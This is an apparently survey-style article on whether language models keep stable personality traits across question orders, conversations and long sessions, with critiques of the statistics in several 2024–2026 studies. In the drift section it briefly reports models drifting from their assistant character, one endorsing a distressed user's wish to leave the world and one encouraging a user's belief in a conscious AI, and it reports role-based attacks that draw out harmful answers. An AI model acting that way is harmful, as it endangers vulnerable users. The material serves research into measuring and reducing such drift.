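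Human ratings are still necessary because two LLM judges can make the same mistakes. People fluent in both languages could rate a sample of the dialogues to check whether the Japanese speakers really seem calmer. Each language needs its own check. In one study described in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), agreement between people and an LLM judge averaged a kappa of 0.49 when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they rated one at a time, as Gemini did here. Agreement was especially low for Bengali with both methods.

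### The same personality in four situations

Role had a large effect in the shop experiment. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) studied such effects in a wider range of situations in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They instructed an agent to be high or low on one Big Five trait and paired it with an agent that had no assigned personality. The two made small talk, negotiated over a refund and a bad review, or decided together which artworks to save from a museum fire. In the fourth situation, the agent with the assigned trait comforted its partner.

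Whether trait expression changed across situations depended on how the researchers measured it. Counts of words in psychological categories barely changed. Agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion in all four situations, and disagreeable ones scored 4.6 or 4.7. An LLM judge's ratings separated agents high and low in a trait more clearly in small talk and the museum task than in the negotiation and the comforting task. But part of this change could come from the judge, because the researchers had told it what the situation was, and a judge that knows it is rating a dispute may treat an angry reply as normal.

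The agents' decisions provide evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's impression. The table shows how often the two agents reached agreement.

| Assigned trait | Refund, high | Refund, low | Museum, high | Museum, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
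| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

The situation affected agreement rates much more than the trait did. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both tasks, but for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism the order reversed between tasks. These reversals may be due to chance. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten dialogues per condition. If there were ten, each gap in the refund task is a difference of one or two dialogues. Even the gap between 90% and 30% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the table contains ten comparisons.

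Agreeableness also consistently affected how far agents compromised. Agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40% of the refund, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10%. In the museum task, each agent started with a ranking of five artworks that was the reverse of its partner's. On a scale where fully adopting the partner's ranking counted as 12 points, agreeable agents moved about 6 or 7 points and disagreeable ones less than 3.

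### Adaptation or inconsistency

Han and colleagues interpret these changes through Whole Trait Theory, an account of human personality. Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) explain in *Whole trait theory* that a trait has a descriptive part and an explanatory part. The descriptive part is a distribution of states, or how often a person acts at each level of the trait. The explanatory part is the mental processes that produce those states, such as goals and beliefs. An extravert's distribution is therefore centred on the talkative end, but an extravert may still be quiet for much of the day.

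Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day for weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative person at a party is often not the most talkative in a seminar. But people's average behaviour in one week correlated with their average in another at about 0.9.

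Both findings can be true because averaging smooths out the variation from one occasion to the next. If single occasions correlate at 0.3, averages over 20 occasions correlate at about 0.90, according to the formula for Cronbach's alpha with occasions in place of items. One conversation is therefore a poor guide to the next, even for a person with a perfectly stable trait, and researchers need to average a personality score over many situations or state which situation it describes.

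This account makes it too easy to excuse any change in a model as adaptation. If a change is adaptation, the model should at least behave similarly when the same situation recurs. The openness ratings from the shop experiment meet this test reasonably well, since role explained 25% of the variation and chance differences between dialogues explained only 20%. A reversal in how models rank between situations doesn't prove inconsistency, because people's rankings also change between situations.

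A repeatable change can still be unsuitable. For example, a chatbot that says it is lonely whenever a user asks for a warmer tone is predictable but unhelpful. Han and colleagues argue that the changes they saw were coherent rather than random, but say further work is needed to establish whether these changes serve a purpose, as they do in people.

Human data could in principle show how much variation is normal. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) scored three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, all from different forums, and attributed 74% of the variation to differences between posts by the same person. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) corrected for the small number of posts and estimated that differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in Big Five scores. When Claude Haiku 4.5 played these users from fixed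 descriptions, differences between the characters accounted for 91% of the variation, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the situation.

The model was far too rigid by this comparison, but the human figure is a questionable benchmark. If only 1.3% of the variation (the unrounded average) lies between people, their average scores on one set of 20 posts would correlate with those on another set at about 0.2, far below the 0.9 that Fleeson reports. GPT-4o produced the scores by answering questionnaires as if it had written each post, and this method may miss most of the stable differences between people.

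### Recovering an assigned trait

*Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assigned traits come through in conversation, using debates between two agents on 100 topics. Each agent was assigned to be high or low on all five traits at once. Judges who hadn't seen the assignments labelled each trait as high or low from the finished debate. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as judge, recovered the first speaker's traits when GPT-4o debated GPT-4o-mini.

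| Trait | High recovered | Low recovered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 97% | 57% | 77% |
| Openness | 98% | 31% | 65% |
| Conscientiousness | 97% | 13% | 55% |
| Extraversion | 63% | 92% | 78% |
| Neuroticism | 31% | 97% | 64% |

The 97% recovery of high conscientiousness means little, because the judge called nearly everyone conscientious. A judge that labelled every speaker "high" would recover 100% of the high traits and none of the low ones, for an average of 50%. The debate format may partly explain why so many speakers were labelled conscientious, since a careless person is hard to portray in short, reasoned arguments.

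The results differed with other judges. With Qwen 2.5 as judge, the average for the same speaker rose to 61% for conscientiousness but fell to 55% for extraversion. Poor recovery can therefore mean that the speaker didn't express the trait or that the judge missed it, and the experiment had no human labels for the traits to help distinguish the two. The researchers also restated the traits before every turn, so the results don't show whether an agent would keep its character over a long conversation.

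High neuroticism was recovered poorly in the debates, whereas the neuroticism instruction dominated the ratings in the shop experiment. The shop prompt gave six vivid adjectives for a single trait, while the debate prompt gave only the word "high" next to neuroticism, along with settings for four other traits. How well an assigned trait shows in dialogue therefore depends on how the prompt assigns it.

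### Assigned and default personalities

All three experiments test assigned personalities, which may not behave like a model's default personality. A strong instruction can make a model look more stable than it is. If the neuroticism adjectives push the rating to 5 in both languages, the ratings can't show a difference between the languages. An instruction can also make a model look less stable, as when a self-pitying character has to sell microwave ovens.

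In the English–Japanese experiment, nine of the 54 combinations assigned no trait. One of these nine had one of the two largest differences between the languages, but its prompt asked for an emotional style. Only casual chat with no style instruction comes close to a model's default character. To test whether that character carries over to Japanese, researchers would need many more such conversations, on varied topics and with several models.

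## Questionnaire answers after earlier turns

Many of the questionnaire studies above put each statement in a fresh chat, so they did not test whether earlier turns would change the answer. Researchers have tested this in two ways, by keeping earlier questionnaire items in the chat and by holding a conversation before the questionnaire. The largest experiment, PERSIST, used only the first method.

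### One questionnaire in 250 orders

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) collected more than two million answers to the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. The Short Dark Triad adds 27 statements about manipulativeness, self-importance and callousness to the BFI's 44, for a total of 71. The model received one statement at a time and replied with a digit from 1 to 5. Each statement and answer stayed in the conversation, so the model rated the last BFI statement with 43 of its own earlier ratings in the context.

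Each model answered the questionnaire at temperature zero with its items in 250 random orders. If each item had been asked in a fresh chat, the order couldn't have mattered, because the model would have seen the same text each time. The variation between orders therefore measures how much earlier items and answers affected later answers.

Tosato and colleagues report 25 models in their abstract but list 29 in the methods section. Their August 2025 preprint listed 25, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The published version adds two GPT-OSS and two Claude models, which were used only in the tests of reasoning. The comparisons of wording and history cover 23 models, only four of which have more than 50 billion parameters.

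The main result is a standard deviation for each question, calculated over the 250 runs. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. The evidence about very large models is limited, because only three models in the study are known to be that large, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. In the preprint, Tosato and colleagues put the figure at 0.4 and the average shift from reordering at 20% of the scale. The published version changes the first figure to 0.3 and replaces the second with the phrase "large shifts".

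If a model answered a question with 5 in nine orders out of ten and 4 in the tenth, the standard deviation for that question would be 0.3. Larger models also gave answers nearer the ends of the scale, which leaves less room for variation. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the larger models' steadiness.

### When earlier answers steady a model

Reordering the statements has no effect without history, so the researchers used paraphrases to test the effect of history directly. Qwen3 235B wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. The researchers then measured how much each model's answers varied between paraphrases, with and without the earlier items in view.

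Keeping the conversation history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger ones more consistent. In the 2024 workshop paper *LLMs and Personalities*, Tosato and Hegazy were surprised to find that history increased variability. The later study shows that the effect depends on model size.

One plausible explanation is that a capable model treats its earlier answers as a description of itself and gives later answers that are consistent with it. If it has agreed that it is talkative, it disagrees that it is quiet, however the statement is worded. A weaker model's answers may instead depend on less relevant features of the history, such as the last few digits it gave. The experiment didn't test either mechanism.

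Both effects were statistically significant at the 0.001 level, but this is weak evidence about other large models. In the preprint's test of paraphrasing, the 284 observations from the four large models were single questions, 71 per model. Questions put to the same model aren't independent evidence about models in general. The correlation between model size and the effect of history is better evidence because it was calculated across models. It was −0.51 (p = 0.013).

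For the four large models, rewording the statements also caused more variation than reordering them. Asking each item in a fresh chat removes the effect of order, but it makes these models' answers more sensitive to wording, because the model no longer has earlier ratings to be consistent with. A researcher who uses fresh chats with a large model should therefore average over several wordings.

### Reasoning, rewritten items and personas

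In PERSIST, reasoning before answering made models' answers less consistent. The two GPT-OSS models varied more at each higher level of reasoning effort, and the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without. The researchers read the reasoning and found that models justified their answers differently from run to run and so reached different ratings.

At the same time, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more certain of each answer. Tosato and colleagues measured certainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to its answer. High certainty about a rating doesn't mean the model would give the same rating again. A model can give its chosen digit a probability of 0.99 (a perplexity of 1.01) in every run and still choose 4 in some runs and 2 in others.

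These tests used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. A model that writes several hundred words before its rating has many more chances to diverge at random than one that writes a single digit. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from this randomness rather than from the order of the questions. Repeating one order many times would show how much.

The researchers also rewrote items that seemed to presuppose a human life, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the new items varied about as much between question orders as answers to the originals (p = 0.29), so ill-fitting questions don't seem to be the main cause of the instability. But 15 of the 71 statements are the same in both versions, and nobody has validated the rewritten ones. Contreras's items, written for language models from the start, produced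 more coherent factors, but that result concerns how the items group together, not whether their order affects the answers.

Models answered more consistently when assigned a Buddhist monk persona and less consistently when assigned one based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be a marker of misalignment. The evidence for this is weak, because the preprint's figures show no significant increase in inconsistency for their antisocial persona, the more obvious example of a misaligned character.

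### What 0.3 means for comparing two models

The figure of 0.3 applies to single questions, and a trait score averages several of them. Suppose each of a trait's *n* items has a standard deviation of *s* between orders, and that after rescoring, the shifts in any two items correlate at *r*. The standard error of the trait score, averaged over *m* random orders, is

SE = *s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / (*n* *m*))

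Averaging over items largely cancels the shifts if each item shifts independently (*r* = 0), but it doesn't help at all if an early answer pushes all the later ones towards the same end of the trait (*r* = 1). The true value of *r* is probably between the two.

The table uses the BFI's eight extraversion items and *s* = 0.3. The last two columns give the gap needed to tell two models apart at the 5% level, which is 1.96 × √2 × SE. The formula assumes that both models have the same *s* and that each takes the test in its own random orders.

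| *r* | SE, one order | SE, 250 orders | Gap needed, one order | Gap needed, 250 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.012 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

Suppose one model scores 3.8 for extraversion and another scores 3.5. With a single order, this gap of 0.3 barely counts as a real difference in the top row and doesn't count as one in the other rows. With 250 orders, it clearly counts as real in every row. But a study doesn't need that many orders. When *r* is 0.3, about 27 are enough to detect a gap of 0.1.

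These figures are slightly optimistic because items differ in how much they vary. If half the items never changed and the other half had a standard deviation of 0.6, the average standard deviation would still be 0.3, but the values in the top row would be about 40% higher.

Using more question orders reduces only the random part of the error, not any effect the questionnaire has on the average. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives an example from outside personality research. Gemini played 1,141 Korean survey respondents and answered 36 questions about media use in a single request. Up to 14% of the personas changed their answer to a question when the researchers repeated the survey in the same order, compared with up to 32% when they shuffled the questions.

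Shuffling also raised the averages on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. In the original order these items were grouped together, and Gemini tended to rate them all low. Mixing them with yes/no questions weakened that tendency. So a questionnaire's score in its published order can differ systematically from its average over random orders, however precisely each is measured.

How much such a shift changes a trait score depends on how the items are keyed. Contreras notes that 16 of the BFI's 44 items are reverse-keyed, which gives response bias an average weight of about 0.27. If the earlier items made a model agree more with every item by 0.3 points, its trait scores would move by only about 0.08 on average. If they instead changed how extraverted it claimed to be by 0.3 points, its extraversion score would change by the full 0.3. Reporting forward and reverse items separately would show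 which had happened.

### A values questionnaire after a conversation

PERSIST's "history" consists entirely of questionnaire items and ratings. It therefore measures how a model answers the fortieth question of a personality test, not how it would answer after forty messages about a holiday or a coding bug. This design can't support the conclusions that Tosato and colleagues draw about therapy and teaching sessions.

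An older study, *Stick to your role!* (2024), came closer to ordinary use. The researchers had a model chat with a second copy of itself that played a human user. The opening message set the topic, such as a joke, a poem or chess. They then gave the model a 40-item questionnaire that measures ten values, including benevolence, tradition and power. They added each item separately to the same finished conversation, so no answer could influence another. This separates the effect of the conversation from the carry-over between answers that PERSIST measures.

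In the test of conversation length, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the most stable of the 21 models, played 60 characters from Tolkien's books. Rank-order stability, which here measures how consistently the characters kept their order on a value from topic to topic, fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Most of the drop came before message 35. Ipsative stability, which measures how consistently each character kept its own order of values, hardly changed.

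The two diverged because the characters became more alike. If Gandalf and Sauron both move towards the profile of a helpful assistant, each will put benevolence above power whatever the topic, so ipsative stability stays high. But their benevolence scores become so close that a change of topic can reverse which character scores higher.

A simple model gives an estimate of how much the characters converged. Let *C* be the variance between characters that persists across topics and *E* the variance that comes from the particular topic. The correlation between two topics is then *C* / (*C* + *E*), so *C* is 0.72 times *E* when the correlation is 0.42, and 0.18 times *E* when it is 0.15. If *E* stayed the same, *C* fell to about a quarter of its original size, and the typical difference between two characters fell to about half.

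The high ipsative figure comes from comparing conversations of the same length on different topics. The researchers didn't correlate a character's values after three messages with its values after 43, so a character could entirely replace its own profile with the assistant's and still have high ipsative stability at both points.

For someone choosing between models, the results without an assigned character matter more. In that condition, Mixtral's ipsative stability across topics was 0.84. Among the stable models tested in longer conversations, ipsative stability didn't fall as the conversations grew. Some other models scored low even after short chats, including the base version of Llama 2 70B at 0.17. However, the rank-order results compare characters played by one model, so they don't show whether one model stays more benevolent than another after a long chat. All 21 models are also long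 out of date.

### Newer models

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, tested seven more recent models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each conversation, the model described a typical working day to a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed a 12-item self-report scale of ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36. Each model played people with low, moderate and high levels of ADHD in separate conversations, and had no assigned character in others.

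When the models weren't playing a character, their average score was very stable. It was 14.9 at turn 6, 15.2 at turn 12 and 15.3 at turn 18, compared with 14.7 in a separate experiment with a single turn before the questionnaire. No model's average moved by more than 1.6 points, or 0.13 points per item, between turns 6 and 18.

But the self-reported score poorly described what the models had said. Three LLM judges rated the same conversations for signs of ADHD and gave the models without a character between 1.4 and 1.8 points out of 36. An average self-report of 15 is 1.25 per item on a scale from 0 to 3, close to the midpoint of 1.5. Models that habitually gave middling answers would get about the same total at any turn, whatever the conversation had been about.

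A score can also stay the same when it should change. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, had models play people with various levels of depression, and put a long counselling conversation before the test. The average depression level on a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 3, changed by only 0.08. In an alternative test, a small Qwen3 model interpreted the characters' responses to pictures, inkblots and unfinished sentences, and the level changed by 0.80. When two other models did the interpreting, it changed by 0.07 or less. Even before the conversation, the questionnaire matched the assigned level of depression for only 13% of the characters, so its stable scores don't show that it was accurate. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the Big Five, because they didn't expect brief counselling to change personality.

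One Big Five experiment used current models, but its earlier turns were designed to provoke a change. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models play 100 invented people. Each persona took the BFI, read that they had just married, lost their job or gone through one of nine other life events, wrote a reflection on the event and took the BFI again. The table gives the average size of the change in a trait score, in points on the five-point scale. The last column shows how many of the clear changes kept their direction after three turns on unrelated subjects.

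| Model | Repeated with no event | After event and reflection | Same direction after three more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 82% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.080 | 0.144 | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 85% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.042 | 0.134 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.051 | 0.157 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.027 | 0.157 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.025 | 0.228 | 67% |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.028 | 0.237 | 63% |

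Every model's scores changed more after an event than between two plain administrations, so what comes before a questionnaire does affect the score. The three small models had the most consistent scores across plain administrations, yet two of them changed the most after an event. A good retest result in a fresh chat therefore doesn't guarantee a steady score in conversation. The five large models' scores changed modestly, by 0.100 to 0.157 on average. This is about the effect of moving one answer on the extraversion scale by one point, which changes the score by 0.125.

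The changes had little to do with the particular event. In the main experiment, with 11 models, traits known to change in people after an event shifted no more often than traits with no documented change. All the models tended to make retired people more conscientious, but real retirees become less conscientious. The models seem to have reacted to eventful text in general. A user who tells a chatbot about a divorce might cause a similar reaction.

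None of these newer experiments gave a Big Five questionnaire to a current model with no assigned character after an ordinary conversation. The method in *Stick to your role!* would suit that test well. A researcher could take real conversations of different lengths, ask each BFI item in a separate copy of each conversation, and compare the answers with those from a fresh chat. With a dozen or more models, the researcher could also check whether the most extraverted model in a fresh chat is still the most extraverted forty messages later.

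## How a model's character changes over a long conversation

A questionnaire at the end of a conversation shows how a model rates itself at that point, but not how it behaved along the way. Other researchers have tracked the model's replies or internal state from turn to turn. They call the changes "drift", but they use the word for different things.

A model can stop following an instruction, such as a request to answer only in French, or gradually stop playing an assigned persona. In both cases it tends to return to its ordinary behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona became more like the same models without one as dialogues grew longer.

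A model with no assigned persona can drift away from its default assistant character. A default personality score describes that character, so this drift directly affects whether the score still applies. Losing an assigned persona, by contrast, may bring a model closer to its default score. Forgetting an instruction affects the score only if the instruction shapes the model's character, as when a company tells its chatbot to be cheerful.

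### Finding the assistant character inside a model

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default character of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in the models' activations.

They began with 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system messages, which gave 1,200 answers. An LLM judge removed the answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two:

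axis = average for the default assistant − average of the role vectors

To place a new reply on the axis, they average its activations into a vector *h* and compute

position = *h* · *v*

where *v* is the axis scaled to a length of one and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A high value means that the reply resembles the default assistant.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for the assistant and (1, 2) for the roles. The assistant axis would then run along the first number. Replies at (4, 2) and (4, 9) would both have a position of 4, even though their second numbers are far apart. Likewise, a real model could become blunter or more talkative without moving along the axis, so a steady position doesn't guarantee steady personality traits.

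Two checks support the interpretation of the axis. First, leaving out the default assistant, Lu and colleagues found the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default assistant lay almost at the consultant end. Second, they pushed the activations along the axis while the models were answering. When the activations were pushed away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more readily, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

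The axis is also related to the Big Five traits. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful, which are signs of agreeableness. Gemma also used fewer words associated with extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama used fewer associated with openness. The study didn't compute Big Five scores during conversations, so the size of any change is unknown.

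### Therapy, philosophy and coding

To test how well a model keeps its default character, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested model had no system message. Each subject had five invented users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per subject for each pairing of a tested model with a model playing the user.

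The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed in their normal assistant range, but they moved much further away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three models showed this pattern, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 simulated the user.

The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's position in its next reply. They ran a regression on vectors representing each message's meaning. The messages explained 53–77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply.

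The second figure may seem to show that messages have little effect on drift, but it is about what we should expect if the latest message matters most. Suppose a model has no memory of its earlier position and

position = β × message + noise

The change between two replies then depends on the difference between two messages, but the regression uses only the later message. If messages explain 65% of the variation in position and consecutive messages correlate at 0.55, the latest message explains only about 10% of the variation in the change.

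However, the regression pooled conversations on all four subjects. A message about grief is easy to distinguish from one about Python, so some of the 53–77% must reflect differences between subjects. Running the same regression on therapy conversations alone would show how much the particular message matters. Earlier turns can also have an indirect effect by influencing what the user says next.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Messages that revealed distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice or pressed the model to describe its inner experience moved them away from it. In one conversation, an opening prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, but it moved back toward the assistant end as the user asked for ordinary explanations about trading. Qwen then refused a request about fake passports in half of the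 repeated runs.

### Position and behaviour

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from the assistant end predicts harmful behaviour. They gave the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the second turn. Each role had ten opening questions, so they could compare the model's position with its rate of harmful answers across 2,750 openings.

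The correlations between position and harm ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 in size, so position accounted for 15–27% of the variation in harm. Replies near the assistant end were rarely harmful, and harmful answers were more common further away. The role also mattered, as a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at a similar distance from the assistant.

These openings assigned the model a role, so the correlations don't show how often a model becomes harmful after drifting on its own. The evidence that this happens comes from individual conversations. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, and in another, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had awakened a conscious AI.

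The researchers also tried a remedy called activation capping, which raises a reply's position to a set minimum whenever it falls lower. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It also removed the harmful behaviour when the researchers replayed the individual conversations. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the position directly and the behaviour changed with it.

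The three models are well below the frontier, and none used reasoning. Applying the method to a newer model requires access to its activations, which outside researchers don't have for proprietary models.

### A personal question after hours of coding

The result for coding may not extend to other questions, because a model can behave like an assistant while it fixes a bug and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 57 real coding-agent sessions from volunteers. They copied each session at several points, told the model in each copy to set the task aside, and asked it a single question, such as "What's your favorite programming language?"

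An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully assistant-like. As a control, the model answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. The researchers measured drift as the average score after the filler minus the average after the real session. In one example, a model denied having a preference after the filler but chose Python after the session.

Researchers continued one session of 1,242 user turns with 23 models, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on the questions about coding. But the session came from a Claude model, and the other models were given Claude's replies as if they were their own, so part of the gap may come from copying Claude's style.

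The main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 across all 57 sessions. When five judges from different developers scored the answers, their scores differed even on the direction of the shift, and their combined average was about 1% of the scale. The size of any one model's gap is therefore uncertain, but Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 showed larger gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 under every judge. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Fable 5.1 fell between them.

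The shift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way into a session, and shrank slightly afterwards. Unrelated coding sessions and sessions in shuffled order produced similar shifts, while filler did not. Real work of this kind seems to change the tone of a model's answers early in a session and to have little further effect in later hours.

Personality questionnaires consist largely of personal questions, so this result may be a better guide to how questionnaire scores change than the models' behaviour during the coding is. The shift mainly affected tone and stated preferences, and the models still gave assistant-like answers to questions about what they are.

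### Earlier evidence of drift

An older experiment established the idea that models drift within a few exchanges. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction from a set of 100, such as always replying in French or responding with joy.

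Li and colleagues replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question and scored the reply with a short computer program. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own instruction less and its partner's more as the rounds went on. They also tested a partner with no instruction, which ruled out the partner's instruction as the explanation for the drift.

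One proposed explanation for why a model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation grows is that it gives them less weight. A language model assigns a weight to each earlier token when it chooses the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the total weight on the system message, which contains the instructions, stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows only that the weight and the model's adherence to its instructions decline together. Increasing the weight made the larger model follow its instructions better, but also reduced its general knowledge somewhat.

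This mechanism can explain why a model stops following an instruction or an assigned persona, but it doesn't explain changes in the default character well, because that character comes from training and the conversation may have no system message.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, came closer to testing the models' default character. They used nine models without assigned personas and had two copies of each discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death. The models completed psychological questionnaires after themes 12, 24 and 36, with the conversation still in their context. The table shows how many of the 40 scales had no statistically significant change.

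| Model | Personality (12 scales) | Relationships and interests (17) | Motivation and emotion (11) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 15 | 4 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 4 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
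| Qwen2 72B | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. The totals across all scales support this, but most of the effect of size comes from the scales for relationships and interests. The effect on personality is less clear, because Mixtral and Qwen each have the same number of stable personality scales at both sizes, and Llama's number falls only at 405 billion parameters.

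The larger models often invented memories and feelings, which then became part of the conversation. Smaller ones more often explained a theme in general terms or said that they were an AI. A small model's scores may therefore have stayed stable because it said less about itself. Counting non-significant changes also makes models with noisy answers look more stable, since even a tiny change can be significant in a model that answers very consistently.

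### When divergence stops growing

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its task over a long conversation settles at a stable level instead of growing with every turn. They measured drift as the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next token and those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

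In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, while the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with those rules, such as adding a personal anecdote to an academic text. In the other, from the τ-bench benchmark, the tested models played customers of a shop or an airline. Both tasks concern goals and instructions, so they provide no direct evidence about a model's default personality.

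The researchers describe the divergence *D* with a simple random process:

next *D* = current *D* + systematic pull + random variation − effect of any reminder

The systematic pull can lower *D* when it is high and raise it when it is low, like a thermostat. To test this, they fitted a line to the changes between turns:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

If *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a fall. The expected change is zero at −*a*/*b*, which the paper takes as the stable level. In the rewriting task without reminders, *b* was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, with an estimated stable level of 1.8. The corresponding values were −1.05 and 14.8 for Llama 3.1 70B, and −1.43 and 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

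However, a slope near −1 can occur without any pull. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around the same average, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and *b* would be −1. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B therefore suggest that one turn's divergence has little effect on the next, not that something restores the model after it drifts.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out a slow rise. If *D* rose by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation each turn, or 1.4 standard deviations over the eight turns, the expected slope would still be about −0.86. The experiment is good evidence against rapid, runaway divergence, but it can't show what happens after 50 turns.

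A model's behaviour can also change while its distance from GPT-4.1 stays constant. For example, it could be too formal early on and too casual later, with the same divergence both times.

### Models that settle into their own patterns

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations between language models end up. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would mostly reflect the speaker.

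Debates between copies of a model began in a similar region of this space, whichever model was used, and then moved towards a region particular to that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, a term from physics for states a system tends to return to. The same pattern appeared when both copies were neutral participants instead of opponents. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

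The paper's main measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as evidence of separate regions. But the distance between two groups of points includes the spread within each group:

score = 1 + (neighbour's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

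The score is always above 1, and two identical groups would score 2. The observed scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. The plots and repeated runs are better evidence for the attractors than these scores.

An LLM judge found recognisable differences in style between the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did. Grok 4.1 agreed least with its partner, while Nemotron was forceful but highly agreeable. If such differences grow over several turns, comparing single replies will understate how much models differ in long conversations.

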